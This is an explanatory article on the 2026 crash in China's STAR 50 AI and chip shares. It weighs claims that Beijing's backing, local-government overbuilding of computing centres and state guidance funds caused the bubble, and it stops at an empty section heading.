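# Beijing's state-led AI investment and China's 2026 AI bubble

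## The fall in Chinese AI shares in 2026 and why Beijing is blamed

Shares in mainland China's leading AI and chip companies lost about 40% of their value in the summer and autumn of 2026. The fall began at the start of July and ended a two-year rally, during which the Chinese government had treated AI as a national priority and state-backed funds had invested in chipmakers, robot makers and AI laboratories. Several commentators blamed Beijing for the fall.

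The usual measure of the fall is the STAR 50, an index of 50 of the largest companies on the STAR Market. The Shanghai Stock Exchange opened this market in June 2019 for companies in high technology and other industries the state considers strategic, according to Xinhua's *Chine : l'indice composite STAR bondit de 12%* (2026). Chinese companies' shares are called A-shares when they trade on the mainland, as all those in the STAR 50 do, and H-shares when they trade in Hong Kong. Some companies have both, and the two can sell at different prices because mainland savers dominate the mainland market, while foreign investors have more influence in Hong Kong.

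### The rise and fall in figures

*A股半年收官：沪指涨3.16%，科创50指数大涨超64%* (管 [Guan], 2026) reports that the STAR 50 rose by 64.25% in the first half of 2026, while the Shanghai Composite, which covers the whole Shanghai exchange, rose by only 3.16%. *A股上半年收官！沪指涨3.16%，科创50涨近64%* (黄 [Huang], 2026) attributes the gains to demand for AI computing, the replacement of foreign products by Chinese ones, and good business for makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. The gains were very narrow. An index of those equipment makers rose by 162% in six months, while the index of Shanghai's 50 biggest companies fell and shares in one well-known liquor maker lost nearly 40%.

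The STAR 50 peaked on 30 June 2026, closing at 2,207.86 points, according to 第一财经 (Yicai) in *今日股市0630丨科创50指数半年大涨超60%* (2026). It had already reached a new record by midday, as 中金在线 (CNFOL) reported in *A股午评：科创50指数涨3.51%续创新高* (2026). The next day it fell 2.48% to 2,153.04, according to 金融界 (JRJ) in *A股收评：沪指全天冲高回落，科创50指数跌2.48％* (2026). On 2 July it fell another 7.7%, which 第一财经's *收盘｜科创50指数跌7.7%* (2026) attributed to chip and computing-hardware shares. The index lost nearly 26% over July as a whole, according to 金融界's *A股收评：创业板指高开回落涨3.06%* (2026).

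Prices recovered somewhat in August. China Economic Review's *STOCK MARKET REVIEW* (2026) recorded 1,788.85 points on 17 August, after a one-day rise of 4.1%. Prices then fell again. In late October Reuters published the analysis that most later accounts draw on, which The Straits Times ran as *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026). It put the fall at 40% in less than four months and the loss at some $480 billion. A 40% fall from the June close would put the index at about 1,325 points.

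About two-thirds of the fall to late October happened in July, so events in August or later can explain only the remaining third. The index had begun the year at roughly 1,344 points, so the crash erased the gains of 2026 and very little more. The heavy losses fell on people who bought in late spring and early summer.

The wider Chinese market also fell, but by less. On 22 October the CSI 300, an index of 300 large mainland companies, entered a bear market, a fall of at least 20% from its peak. America's technology-heavy Nasdaq was then only about 6% below its record.

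The sharpest rebound came on 27 November, when the State Council, China's cabinet, called for state-owned investors to do more to steady the market. The Star reported the day's rise under the headline *China stocks surge most in two years* (2026). The Shanghai Composite gained 3.73% to 3,606.49, and an index of the whole STAR board gained 14.21%, according to Xinhua's *China's major stock indexes surge, chip shares rally* (2026).

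The rebound did not last long. On the afternoon of 1 December the STAR 50 stood at 1,364.87 points, 38% below its June close, according to *科创50指数跌幅扩大至4%* (东方财富网 [Eastmoney], 2026). It fell another 1.6% on 4 December, when the Shanghai Composite closed at 3,618.69, as 钛媒体 (TMTPost) reported in *A股收评：创业板指冲高回落跌超4%*. The STAR 50 had probably fallen below 1,300 by late November, judging by its 1 December level and its gain of around 12% on the day of the rebound. That would make its drop from the June close larger than the 40% in the headlines.

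### Why the losses range from $480 billion to $2.4 trillion

ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion* (2026) gives a much larger figure, which covers all mainland shares since May. It includes banks, liquor makers and power companies as well as chipmakers, and starts from an earlier date than Reuters' $480 billion. The Reuters figure covers only the STAR 50, over a period of less than four months when the index fell by 40%.

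Adding the two figures would double-count losses, because the STAR 50 companies are mainland companies and their losses are already part of the $2.4 trillion. They account for somewhat less than $480 billion of it, because that total is counted from May and these shares were still rising in June, which offsets part of their later fall. Neither figure measures AI shares alone. Many AI companies are outside the STAR 50, and Goldman Sachs estimated that AI shares made up 42% of the combined value of A-shares and H-shares.

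Both are also paper losses. Market value is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares. When it falls by $480 billion, shareholders could sell their shares for that much less than before, but no company has spent the money and no data centre has closed.

### What investors were paying for

A share's trailing price-earnings multiple is its price divided by the company's profit per share over the past year. Reuters reported that the STAR 50 traded at nearly 250 times trailing profits at its peak and still at around 100 times in late October, compared with about 30 times for the Nasdaq 100, the main index of large American technology companies.

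A high multiple makes sense only if profits are going to grow quickly. If the STAR 50's price had stayed the same at a multiple of 250, profits would have had to rise more than eightfold to bring the multiple down to 30, which takes five years of growth at about 53% a year. Starting from a multiple of 100, it takes five years at about 27%. Some young chip companies grow that fast, but it is a lot to expect of 50 companies together. On the day after the peak, a mainland broker, Caixin Securities (财信证券), was already telling clients that technology prices were based on expectations of strong profits, which might not arrive on time. Another, Dongxing Securities, told its clients that day that the upward trend in technology shares had not changed. 金融界 printed both opinions, one after the other.

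A 40% fall in prices would by itself reduce a multiple of 250 to 150, but the reported multiple fell to about 100. Trailing profits may have grown by about half, the multiple may have peaked some time before the index did, or the membership of the index may have changed. China Economic Review reported strong results from chip companies in August, so profit growth is probably part of the explanation. If it is most of the explanation, share prices fell by 40% while the companies' profits were rising.

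### Two meanings of "bubble"

People use the word "bubble" for two different conditions, and much of the argument about Beijing mixes them up.

Shares are in a bubble when their prices are far higher than the companies' likely profits can justify. The evidence comes from price-to-earnings multiples and buyers' behaviour. The STAR 50 index, at 250 times profits, is a strong candidate for a bubble.

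An industry is overbuilt when it has more capacity than customers will pay for, whether that means too many data centres, too many factories or too many companies offering nearly the same product. The signs are idle machines, falling prices and thin margins. D'Silva (2026), in *Has China's AI bubble already burst?*, an explainer for the Indian newsletter Finshots, compares AI with the fibre-optic boom of the 1990s. A breakthrough in 1996 let one cable carry 16 streams of data instead of one, and telecoms companies built for a growth in traffic that came too late for many of them. Many of the companies that laid the cable lost money, even though the internet did change the economy.

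Overpriced shares and overbuilding can each occur without the other. A chipmaker's shares can be extremely overpriced even when its order book is full, and a half-empty data centre owned by a local government has no share price. A crash in shares is therefore poor evidence of overbuilding by itself. It is also poor evidence of industrial failure, and analysts told CNA for *Has China's AI bubble burst?* (2026) that the downturn did not necessarily mean trouble for China's broader AI ambitions.

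### Who blames Beijing, and in what words

Reuters' analysis of the fall found "no obvious selling trigger" and reported that traders had mentioned high prices, tax bills and the threat of foreign bans on Chinese equipment. It did not name the government as the cause, and it discussed the state mainly when describing how investors felt. Chen Wensheng, a small-business owner from the southern province of Hainan, bought into the rally because official support for companies such as the robot maker Unitree gave him confidence. Reuters wrote of frustration that "an investment theme backed by Beijing has ended so badly", which leaves open whether the backing moved prices.

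Leo Wang, a fund manager at Qianchuang Capital in Beijing, came closer to an accusation in the same analysis, complaining of too much emphasis on the weight of technology companies in the main share indexes. Wang said this had distorted investment, creating a severe bubble in some sectors and draining money from others.

The line under the headline of *Why China's AI bubble is bursting*, Schwartz's (2026) explainer for The Week, ties the losses most directly to policy: "The country's big bet on artificial intelligence has created billions in losses". The magazine's summary for search engines replaces "the country's" with "Beijing's". Schwartz then cites different causes. These are high valuations and worries about demand, reported by Reuters, and intense price competition, which the Financial Times attributes to Chinese laboratories' tendency to give their models away and charge for computing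 power. Giving away a model is a business strategy, and Schwartz does not trace it to any order or subsidy. Schwartz does mention Beijing's effort to draw savers into the stock market, but as something the crash endangers.

The ChinaTechNews.com article also frames the fall differently from how it explains it. It opens with investors losing faith in "Beijing's AI boom", but later reports that analysts blame weak consumer spending and doubts about whether AI companies can earn back what they have invested.

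Only D'Silva explicitly makes the causal case, writing that the reason China's bubble burst before America's "comes down to how Beijing fuelled its AI rally." All the articles, including those by D'Silva, Schwartz and ChinaTechNews.com, take the size of the crash from the same Reuters figures, so their agreement does not independently confirm it. None of them measured how much of the rise or the fall came from state action.

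D'Silva makes two separate arguments. They involve different kinds of state money and different kinds of bubble, and one could be right even if the other is wrong.

### The stamp of approval

The first argument is that state backing inflated share prices. State-backed funds put money into chipmakers, robotics companies and AI laboratories. D'Silva writes that in a market where individuals do much of the trading, government backing "acts like an official stamp of approval". Millions of small investors rushed to buy, and prices stopped reflecting profits. With shares at 250 times earnings, a small disappointment was enough to make people sell.

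For the state's endorsement to have pushed up share prices in this way, small investors must have known about the state's involvement and bought because of it. Rising prices and worldwide enthusiasm for AI can each attract buyers without it. There must also have been enough of these buyers to set prices. And shares in companies with state money should have risen further than those in similar companies without it, since otherwise the endorsement made no difference.

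Some evidence fits this argument. Chen's account matches it exactly, but he is only one man. Comments that observers made before people began assigning blame are more useful. In mid-August China Economic Review described investors as "willing to pay for Beijing's technology priorities" and called the rally policy-driven, in a week when figures showed retail sales up by only 0.6% on the year and fixed-asset investment down by 6.7% over seven months. Brokers also used official announcements as a selling point. At the end of July, after the worst month of the fall, China Galaxy Securities assured clients that a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, would have concrete and measurable effects on the technology industry. 金融界 reprinted the note.

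Other evidence fits this explanation less well. Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, two optical parts makers popular during the boom, fell by roughly 60% from their highs. Both supply American data centres, so much of their appeal came from American companies' spending. Reuters also reported that state-backed investors were selling into the rallies to hold prices down, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the government wanted everyone to buy. Small investors may have missed those sales, though, because they are harder to see than the state's name on a list of shareholders.

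The argument also explains the rise better than the fall. Official approval did not disappear on 1 July. D'Silva's example of a disappointment is a 17% drop in Unitree's profits, but Unitree listed only in August, after most of the fall. The high multiple has to explain the rest. Once prices were that far ahead of profits, almost anything could have started the selling, and there may have been no particular trigger.

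### Subsidies and price wars

The second argument, from D'Silva, is that government subsidies encouraged too many companies to build similar AI models and hardware, as happened with solar panels and electric cars. The companies then have to cut prices to survive, so none of them earns much.

This argument requires more things to be true. AI companies must have received subsidies large enough to bring in firms that would otherwise have stayed out. Their products must be similar enough for customers to choose on price. Price cuts must then have reduced profits, or at least convinced investors that they soon would. For the argument to explain the crash, that belief must also have spread among investors at about the time the shares fell.

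D'Silva relies mainly on the comparison with solar panels and cars, and gives no figure for AI subsidies or count of firms. D'Silva writes only that companies "may have to slash prices", and Wang Zhuo, a Shanghai fund manager, likewise told Reuters he expected chipmakers and AI suppliers to end up in a price war "eventually". Fear of a future price war is a good reason to sell a share at 250 times profits, but it is a weaker claim than saying that a subsidised glut had already ruined the industry.

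At the market's peak, there were signs pointing the other way. On 29 June DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI laboratories, told developers that from mid-July it would charge double its normal price at busy hours, 黄 reported in the round-up of the market's record day. Companies with idle computing power do not usually raise prices like this, though one laboratory's prices are weak evidence about data centres elsewhere in the country or about the makers of chips and robots.

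## How priorities set in Beijing become local investment

Beijing mostly names the priority industries, and local officials find the money, sites and companies. This system makes it easy for many separate governments to subsidise the same thing, which a subsidised glut of similar AI projects would require. The central government issued only 13% of the country's industrial-policy documents between 2000 and 2022, while provinces issued 45% and cities 39%, according to *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a research summary from SCCEI, a Stanford University centre. Subsidies appear in 48% of the cities' documents and 25% of the central government's.

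### The national plans

AI became a national priority with the *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), the New Generation AI Development Plan. The State Council, China's cabinet, sent the plan to every provincial government and ministry on 8 July 2017. Its stated aim was to give China a first-mover advantage. Cities reacted quickly. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) lists local AI initiatives from 2017 and 2018 and describes second-tier cities competing with one another for talent.

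The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually known as the "AI Plus" opinions, sets targets for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The State Council, China's cabinet, adopted the opinions on 21 August 2025 and published them five days later. They cover six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, coordinates the work, and every region must "tailor implementation to local conditions".

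These targets cover the use of AI, not the number of data centres or companies. A mayor has little direct control over how many residents use an AI agent, but can much more easily open a computing centre or announce a subsidy. The opinions also include calls for more computing supply and more public money for AI.

The national legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026, according to Xinhua's *Recalibrating officials' understanding of governance achievement* (2026). DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) collects short expert comments on the plan. In it, Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan, and Ben Murphy found the plan ambitious but short on detail.

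Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, said the plan corrects a rush by local governments to build data centres. They had been trying to meet regional digital targets and national performance indicators, often without checking whether anyone needed the facilities. The plan now calls for "orderly construction" of computing infrastructure, which Schaefer reads as Beijing taking back control over where it goes.

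### From ministries to city budgets

Ministries turn a national document into plans for their own industries. The planning commission, for example, followed the AI Plus opinions with a policy on AI in the energy sector up to 2030. CSET, a Georgetown University centre that translates Chinese policy, describes the energy policy as a spinoff covering topics such as predictive maintenance and dangerous jobs in coal mines.

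Provincial leaders begin by declaring their support in public, a ritual known as *biaotai*. In April 2025 Xi Jinping chaired a Politburo session on AI and called for a national mobilisation of resources, according to CSET's translation of the official account. Lingua Sinica, a publication about Chinese media, reports that officials in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong called special meetings that year to carry out Xi's instructions on AI. Zhejiang's Party secretary, Wang Hao, promised a new computing-power system.

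Provinces also set their own numerical targets. In its annual work report for 2024, the south-western province of Guizhou aimed for 200,000 AI chips in its computing centres. Anhui, in the east, aimed for 12,000P of AI computing power, where one P is a thousand trillion operations a second. Shandong wanted at least 25 data centres of the top provincial grade. China Electronics News (2024) collected these targets, which an inspector can check by counting.

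The provinces' plans for 2026 to 2030 continue in the same direction. They mention AI more than 1,400 times, an average of about 45 times each, according to People's Daily's *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026). Twenty-three of the plans cover computing infrastructure, 27 cover high-quality datasets, and 17 cover models and algorithms. Eighteen provinces made plans in the same six fields as the State Council's opinions. The newspaper presents this as differentiated development. The plans are much more alike in infrastructure than in how they use AI, where some provinces do differ. Anhui plans an AI model for electric cars, Henan wants AI in its tourist sites, and Ningxia is assembling data on its wine industry.

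City budgets are at the bottom of the chain. Lian (2026) reports that Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan a year for AI and computing, including 50 million for "computing vouchers", which cover part of a company's bill for computing power. Hohhot has also set up a 3 billion yuan investment fund for AI and related technology, more than 23 times that annual amount. Jiujiang, a river port in Jiangxi province, has named AI a core industry and offers subsidies for computing and electricity. Its 2 billion yuan fund had already paid out 1.085 billion, mainly for power and computing infrastructure, according to Zhang and Xu (2026).

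*中国人工智能政策关联性及区域差异性研究* (Zhao, 2025), a study of regional differences in AI policy, compared 84 local AI policies with 11 central ones. Governments in all four of China's big regions relied mainly on supply-side measures, which give companies inputs such as money, infrastructure or trained staff. Zhao found the combinations of measures rather narrow in every region.

### Postings of three to five years

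An official's career depends on superiors, who judge officials on investment, industrial upgrading and tax revenue, among other things. China Policy's *practising a correct view of political performance* explains that superiors used to look mainly at economic growth, which encouraged officials to borrow and build. Since 2012, the Party has added other criteria, such as living standards.

Leia Wang writes in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that officials change department or region every three to five years, so they favour investments that will show measurable progress before their next review. Wang draws partly on anonymous interviews with investors, former employees of state companies and others in the industry.

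A city leader who takes office in 2024 can plan a computing centre, open it and take credit for it by 2027, while a research programme may need ten years. If the centre then stands half empty, the next leader inherits the problem and may prefer to start something new. In August 2026, Xi called for stronger action against newly appointed officials who neglect problems left by their predecessors, according to China Daily's *Impact of Party-wide campaign lauded* (2026).

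These pressures grew stronger in 2026 because Party and government posts were starting to change hands just as officials were writing their new five-year plans. The Star's *Why is the Communist Party of China warning cadres about their performance?* (2026) reports that the turnover came ahead of the 2027 Party congress and covered posts up to provincial level.

### The money that land sales used to bring

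Local governments also needed to replace the income they had earned from property. Urban land in China belongs to the state, and for years cities earned a large part of their income by selling developers the right to use it. When the property market slumped, income from land fell by about 4 to 5 trillion yuan in five years, and larger transfers from Beijing did not fill the gap.

Many local governments now see AI infrastructure as the replacement for real estate, according to Caixin's September commentary *For China's Local Governments, AI Won't Replace Real Estate* (2026). They are building data centres equipped with AI chips, officially called intelligent computing centres, and funding them with subsidies and special bonds issued to pay for projects. They expect the investment to bring growth, and the growth to bring revenue. Caixin calls this loop a mirage because AI differs from property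 in the jobs it creates, the consumer spending it sets off and its ability to pay for itself.

The last difference, and the most serious for a city treasury, is that the city or one of its companies pays for a computing centre first and has to find customers afterwards. When a city sold land, the developer paid up front and took the risk of building. A manager at one local state-owned company described the result in *警惕算力招商内卷* (Wang, Zhu and Lu, 2026), an investigation of computing subsidies published in Outlook, a weekly magazine of the state news agency Xinhua. The manager said the government wanted cheap computing to attract companies, but private operators refused to supply it, so the state company had to. The subsidies go to the users, and the centre earns enough to cover its running costs but not the depreciation of its equipment.

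The loss of land income does not determine how much each city spends. Wang and colleagues found that places with healthier finances issue most of the computing vouchers. One southern city offers a company up to 10 million yuan a year, ten times the limit in a north-eastern provincial capital. Poorer cities may be more eager for a new source of revenue, but they have less money to attract one.

### Do cities copy Beijing regardless of their strengths?

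In the largest test, *Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (2025), Fang, Li and Lu used language models to identify about 770,000 industrial policies in 3 million government documents from 2000 to 2022, along with the industries each policy targeted. For every city, industry and year from 2001 to 2020, they recorded whether the city had a policy for that industry. On average, a city targeted about 7% of industries in a given year. They then estimated how much more likely a city was to target an industry when its province or the central government also did, controlling for lasting differences between cities and between industries, and for nationwide changes from year to year.

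Cities followed the priorities set above them, mostly in the same year, and they followed their province more closely than they followed Beijing. The central government's choices had little measurable link to those of cities until 2013, but the link then became clearly positive, while Beijing was concentrating political power. Poorer cities followed more closely, as did cities in provinces with more cities whose leaders were competing for promotion. Cities also followed more closely in years when a new mayor or Party secretary took over, which suggests that the reshuffles of 2026 led them to copy AI plans more closely.

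Cities were also more likely to support industries in which they already had an unusually large share of business capital. Fang and colleagues ranked about 330 cities by how early they began to support each industry. Those that joined late were less likely to choose industries that suited them, and relied more on simple tools such as subsidies and cheap land. They attracted less new capital, and their companies gained less revenue and profit from the policy, or even lost some.

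The economists say these results are only descriptive. A city and the central government may both choose robots because robots look promising, without one copying the other. The comparison also covers all industries and ends before ChatGPT's release, so it shows how the system usually works but not how strongly it worked for AI.

*Laboratories of Autocracy*, a VoxChina summary of another large study, also finds a change after 2013. The share of local governments' policies that came from higher levels of government was about 30% larger than before, and a typical directive from Beijing reached almost three times as many prefectures (the level of government below the province). Even so, 82% of local governments' policies between 2004 and 2020 began as local initiatives, and most of those spread only from one locality to another. Local governments therefore do much of their copying without instruction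 from Beijing, which may make it harder for Beijing to stop.

### The warnings of 2025

At a conference on urban development in mid-July 2025, Xi Jinping criticized local governments for always choosing AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles for new projects. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked. The Party's newspaper put his remarks on its front page. Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) linked the criticism to worries about falling prices at home and trade tensions abroad. Xi himself had called for a national effort on AI three months earlier, and analysts cited by Chinascope attributed the local spending to the central government's appeals.

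On 29 August, three days after the AI Plus opinions were published, Zhang Kailin, a deputy director of the planning commission's high-technology department, promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition or a 'follow-the-crowd' approach", Fortune reported. Zhang said provinces should build on their own advantages and complement one another.

The rest of the briefing gave listeners good reason to keep spending. Zhang also promised more investment support for major AI projects (Tan and Ouyang, *AI set for greater policy support*, 2025), and the commission said it would keep issuing vouchers for computing power (Nurmamat, *China doubles down on AI*). Huo Fupeng, who runs one of the commission's research centres, called the next one to two years a "critical window" and urged mobilising resources across society (Xinhua, *China aims for AI application breakthroughs in key sectors*, 2025).

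The same thing happened in December, at the annual conference where China's leaders set economic policy. Xinhua later reported that Xi used the conference to criticise localities for jumping into the chip industry regardless of their circumstances. The conference also resolved to "deepen and expand" AI Plus, according to Huanqiu's *拼抢新赛道!2026年各地拓展"人工智能+"有何新动向?* (2026), and provinces wrote new AI projects into their work reports the following month.

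From February to July 2026 the Party ran a campaign to correct officials' ideas of what counts as good performance. Xie Maosong, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told the South China Morning Post that some officials had blindly pursued AI and electric vehicles to show support for the government's priorities. Xi threatened to hold to account those who "escalate targets layer by layer", as happens when a national goal grows on its way down to the cities.

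### Why the rush continued

Wang and colleagues published their investigation in May 2026, more than nine months after Xi's rebuke and in the middle of the campaign. Cities were still raising their computing subsidies, and in some of the richest cities these covered half of a company's costs. One Yangtze delta city with strong manufacturing but little local need for AI computing had copied its neighbours' voucher scheme and could not give all the vouchers away. Another place had built a large computing centre although local demand was less than a third of its capacity.

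Local officials told reporters that they knew they should act within their means but were afraid of missing an opportunity and falling behind neighbouring cities. This is probably the best explanation for their investment, because it comes from the people making the decisions and fits how superiors compare cities within a province. A mayor who holds back alone loses companies to the city next door, and the country still ends up with too many computing centres. Each mayor would be better off if all of them held back, but none can make the others do so.

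Beijing's warnings were vague. It told provinces to develop AI according to their strengths, and almost any province can point to one, such as cheap electricity, factories or tourists. Fortune noted that the planning commission did not say which part of the industry needed restraint. Beijing did set firm limits on approvals for new data centres, but some cities got round them by having private companies build the centres, or by having state companies buy the servers without formally building a centre.

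Leia Wang offers a less charitable explanation, writing that many observers doubt Beijing will ever act forcefully, because excess capacity lowers prices and so spreads AI through the economy. The August briefing is consistent with this view, but equally consistent with a government that wanted more AI and less duplication and had no way to get both.

Officials could also justify building by pointing to rising demand. China's daily use of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, grew from 100 trillion at the end of 2025 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026. Some of the local capacity may still find customers, but they may be outside the city that paid for it.

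Even a firm order in July 2025 might not have changed much before the shares fell. Fang and colleagues found that when governments turned against an industry in the past, the number of new companies entering it took about two years to fall.

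## Government guidance funds and state venture capital

Chinese governments also support AI by buying stakes in young companies, mainly through government guidance funds. These funds are seeded with public money to draw other investors into industries the state favours. The central government began using them in 2005, according to *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* (Wei, Ang and Jia, 2023). *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found that local governments set up an average of 238 a year from 2013 to 2018.

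A venture fund collects money from investors, called limited partners, and a manager uses it to buy stakes in start-ups. The investors make a profit if the fund later sells those stakes for more, often after the start-ups list on a stock exchange. In a guidance fund, a government is one of the investors and sometimes also the manager.

### How the money reaches a start-up

The planning commission and the Ministry of Finance launched the national venture capital guidance fund on 26 December 2025. The central government gave it 100 billion yuan, about $14 billion, as Ouyang reported in *State VC fund primed to back future sectors* (2025). The national fund invests in three regional funds, which cover the area around Beijing, the Yangtze delta, and the southern cities around Guangzhou and Hong Kong. The regional funds invest in sub-funds, which private venture firms typically run, and the sub-funds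 buy stakes in start-ups. Officials expect more than 600 sub-funds, according to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025).

Each level adds conditions. The ministries gave the fund a 20-year life and reserved at least 70% of its capital for companies at the earliest stages. The regional funds limit investment to their own part of the country and to strategic fields such as chips, quantum technology and AI. The managers of the sub-funds must then raise more money from local governments, state companies, banks and private investors, who set their own terms. Local governments often want a reinvestment requirement, which obliges a company to bring business back to the area. Private investors usually want a redemption clause, which makes the company buy back their stake if it misses a target such as a listing date. Leia Wang reports that some state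 investors also require managers to clear every decision with them, and that others veto or choose companies.

The government wants the fund to mobilise a trillion yuan. Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026) quotes a senior official giving this as the fund's estimated total size, while Zhu (2025), in *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology*, treats it as an upper limit. To reach it, other investors would have to put in nine yuan for every yuan from the central government. The three regional funds have registered capital of roughly 30 to 47 billion yuan each and at most about 124 billion together, not much more than the central government put in. Investors would have to put nearly all the rest into the sub-funds. With 600 sub-funds, each would need about 1.7 billion yuan on average, including some 170 million from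 Beijing.

Much of the trillion might be public money too. Officials speak of attracting "social capital". According to a translator's note to the *Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council* (2025), which set rules for these funds, the term covers any money from outside government budgets, including money from state companies and state banks.

### Why the state came to dominate

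Chen (2026) calls the state China's biggest technology venture capitalist in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, but it did not always hold that position. Foreign firms such as IDG and Goldman Sachs helped fund the first Chinese internet giants, and in 2018 foreign investors took part in deals worth 54.8% of all Chinese venture investment. By 2023 their share had fallen to about 20%, according to Wang. In August 2023 President Biden ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies. By the time the order took effect in January 2025, many firms had already split off their Chinese businesses or left. Funds that raise dollars supplied nearly 14% of new venture money in 2021 and barely 1% by early 2025.

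Private Chinese investors could not fill the gap, partly because of Beijing's own decisions. In 2018 new asset-management rules restricted the wealth-management products that had been the largest source of private money for venture funds. In 2021 the government cracked down on big technology companies. Regulators fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan for anticompetitive behaviour and investigated the ride-hailing company DiDi as it pursued a New York listing, which it later had to give up. Chinese companies also risked removal from US exchanges under an American law, because of a dispute over audits. Investors had counted on American listings to sell their stakes, so they now had less reason to fund new companies.

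In 2024, venture funds raised less than in almost any year of the previous decade, and state capital supplied 82% of new contributions from limited partners. The state's share rose partly because other investors left, so the percentage alone doesn't show how much more the state was spending.

Tng and George (2026), in *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market*, a study for the data company PitchBook, counted more than 140 AI deals with government-linked investors in 2025, up from fewer than ten a year before 2018. Venture firms took part in about 1,200 deals. Deal counts understate the role of state money, because a private firm that invests it appears in the records under its own name. Beraja and colleagues found that 73% of the money from government funds went through other funds before it reached a company.

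Tng and George also give a much lower figure for foreign investors than Wang, whose figure covers venture investment of every kind. Even at their peak between 2018 and 2021, foreign investors took part in deals worth only 9% to 10% of Chinese AI venture investment. If PitchBook's count is about right, the loss of foreign money did less direct damage to AI than to Chinese start-ups in general.

The state's position in venture capital grew stronger in 2026. June was the first month in 12 years in which no new private equity or venture fund manager won approval to register, according to China Money Network's *China's Venture Ecosystem Faces Transformation Amid Stricter Regulations and State Capital Influence* (2026). A State Council directive, Document No. 54, had required local financial officials and securities regulators to assess each fund before it could register. Yue (2026), in *Stricter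 Rules, State Capital Are Rewiring China's Venture Ecosystem*, concluded that the rules were removing weak firms and leaving rich state funds to dominate. Caixin's weekly magazine reported in August that the AI boom was still reviving fundraising, investment and sales of stakes. Some foreign investors were returning as partners of local-government funds, according to Yicai's *VC Firms, Local Government Funds Ally to Back Chinese Tech Startups*.

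### How much money there is

The total usually cited for guidance funds is 7.7 trillion yuan (about $1.1 trillion) at the end of 2024, from the Chinese research firm Zero2IPO. Wang notes that this is the money investors have committed, which may be much more than they have paid in. The total also includes funds that build infrastructure with private partners. The other 2,023 funds had commitments of 6.44 trillion yuan, or 62% of their 10.39 trillion yuan target.

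Actual investment is far smaller. Public and private investment in Chinese start-ups and other private companies fell for the fourth year in a row in 2024, to 638.1 billion yuan, according to Tsinghua University figures in China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. At the 2024 rate, investing the 7.7 trillion yuan would take about 12 years.

Estimates of the share that went to AI depend on what counts as an AI company. Beraja and colleagues estimate that AI companies received 23% of government funds' investment between 2000 and 2023, or $184 billion. They identified about 1.4 million AI companies by searching business registrations for terms including "big data" and "automation". PitchBook's definition must be much narrower, because its yearly totals for all Chinese AI venture deals from 2016 to 2023, state and private, add up to only about $105 billion.

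Money set aside specifically for AI is easier to identify. In January 2025, days after Washington tightened chip export controls, the industry and finance ministries set up the National AI Industry Investment Fund with 60 billion yuan, about $8.2 billion. It invests in young companies across the industry, from computing power and data to robots and self-driving vehicles. Some of its money came from the third phase of the Big Fund, China's main state fund for semiconductors, so adding the two totals would count that money twice.

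These sums are important to start-ups but small compared with the stock market. AI venture deals totaled $10.5 billion in 2025, about 2% of the $480 billion that the STAR 50 companies lost in the crash. Rules issued in January 2026 also bar government investment funds from buying listed shares, with exceptions such as new shares sold directly to chosen investors. The funds' purchases therefore probably did little to raise share prices. The funds could still have affected prices by deciding which companies survived long enough to list, or by giving small investors confidence.

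The timing also limits how much of the rally the national venture fund can explain. The fund began operating only six months before the market peaked, well over a year into the rally. Wang counted a little over 25 deals by its regional funds in the months after the launch.

### How patient money becomes impatient

Chinese leaders call long-term investment that can survive losses "patient capital", and guidance funds are supposed to provide it. The funds nominally invest for 15 to 20 years, but Wang writes that by the time the money reaches a company, the people handing it over often want results in three to five years.

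Part of the pressure comes from local officials' short postings, since a reinvestment requirement gives them something to show before they leave. The company may have to open an office or factory in their city, or bring money into the local economy in some other way. It may also have to divert staff and cash from longer-term research.

Private managers have deadlines too, since Chinese venture funds have shorter lives than Western ones. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain a redemption clause, and in about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. The clause makes the investment close to a loan, because the investor shares in the gains if the company does well but can demand the original money back with interest if it misses its target. Funds have begun to enforce these clauses aggressively, going after founders' own property and having those who cannot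 pay put on a national blacklist of debtors. Guidance from China's Supreme People's Court added to the time pressure by saying that investors must use a redemption right within six months after it is triggered. A fund that waits may lose its claim, or find that others have already taken the company's cash.

AI companies are badly placed to meet these deadlines. The median time before investors could exit a Chinese AI company, usually through a listing, rose from five or six years in the late 2010s to nearly ten in 2025, according to Tng and George. A company developing at a normal speed can therefore miss a listing date its investors set for year five.

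Beijing knows about these problems. In January 2025 the State Council told local governments not to create funds to attract companies, and encouraged but did not require them to reduce or abolish reinvestment ratios. It also said evaluators should not judge a fund by the loss on a single project or in a single year. The national venture fund has no reinvestment requirement, but its sub-funds still have to raise most of their money elsewhere, and a city that contributes can ask for something in return. Each city also has good reason to keep its own reinvestment requirement as long as its neighbours do.

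### Why investors crowd into the same fields

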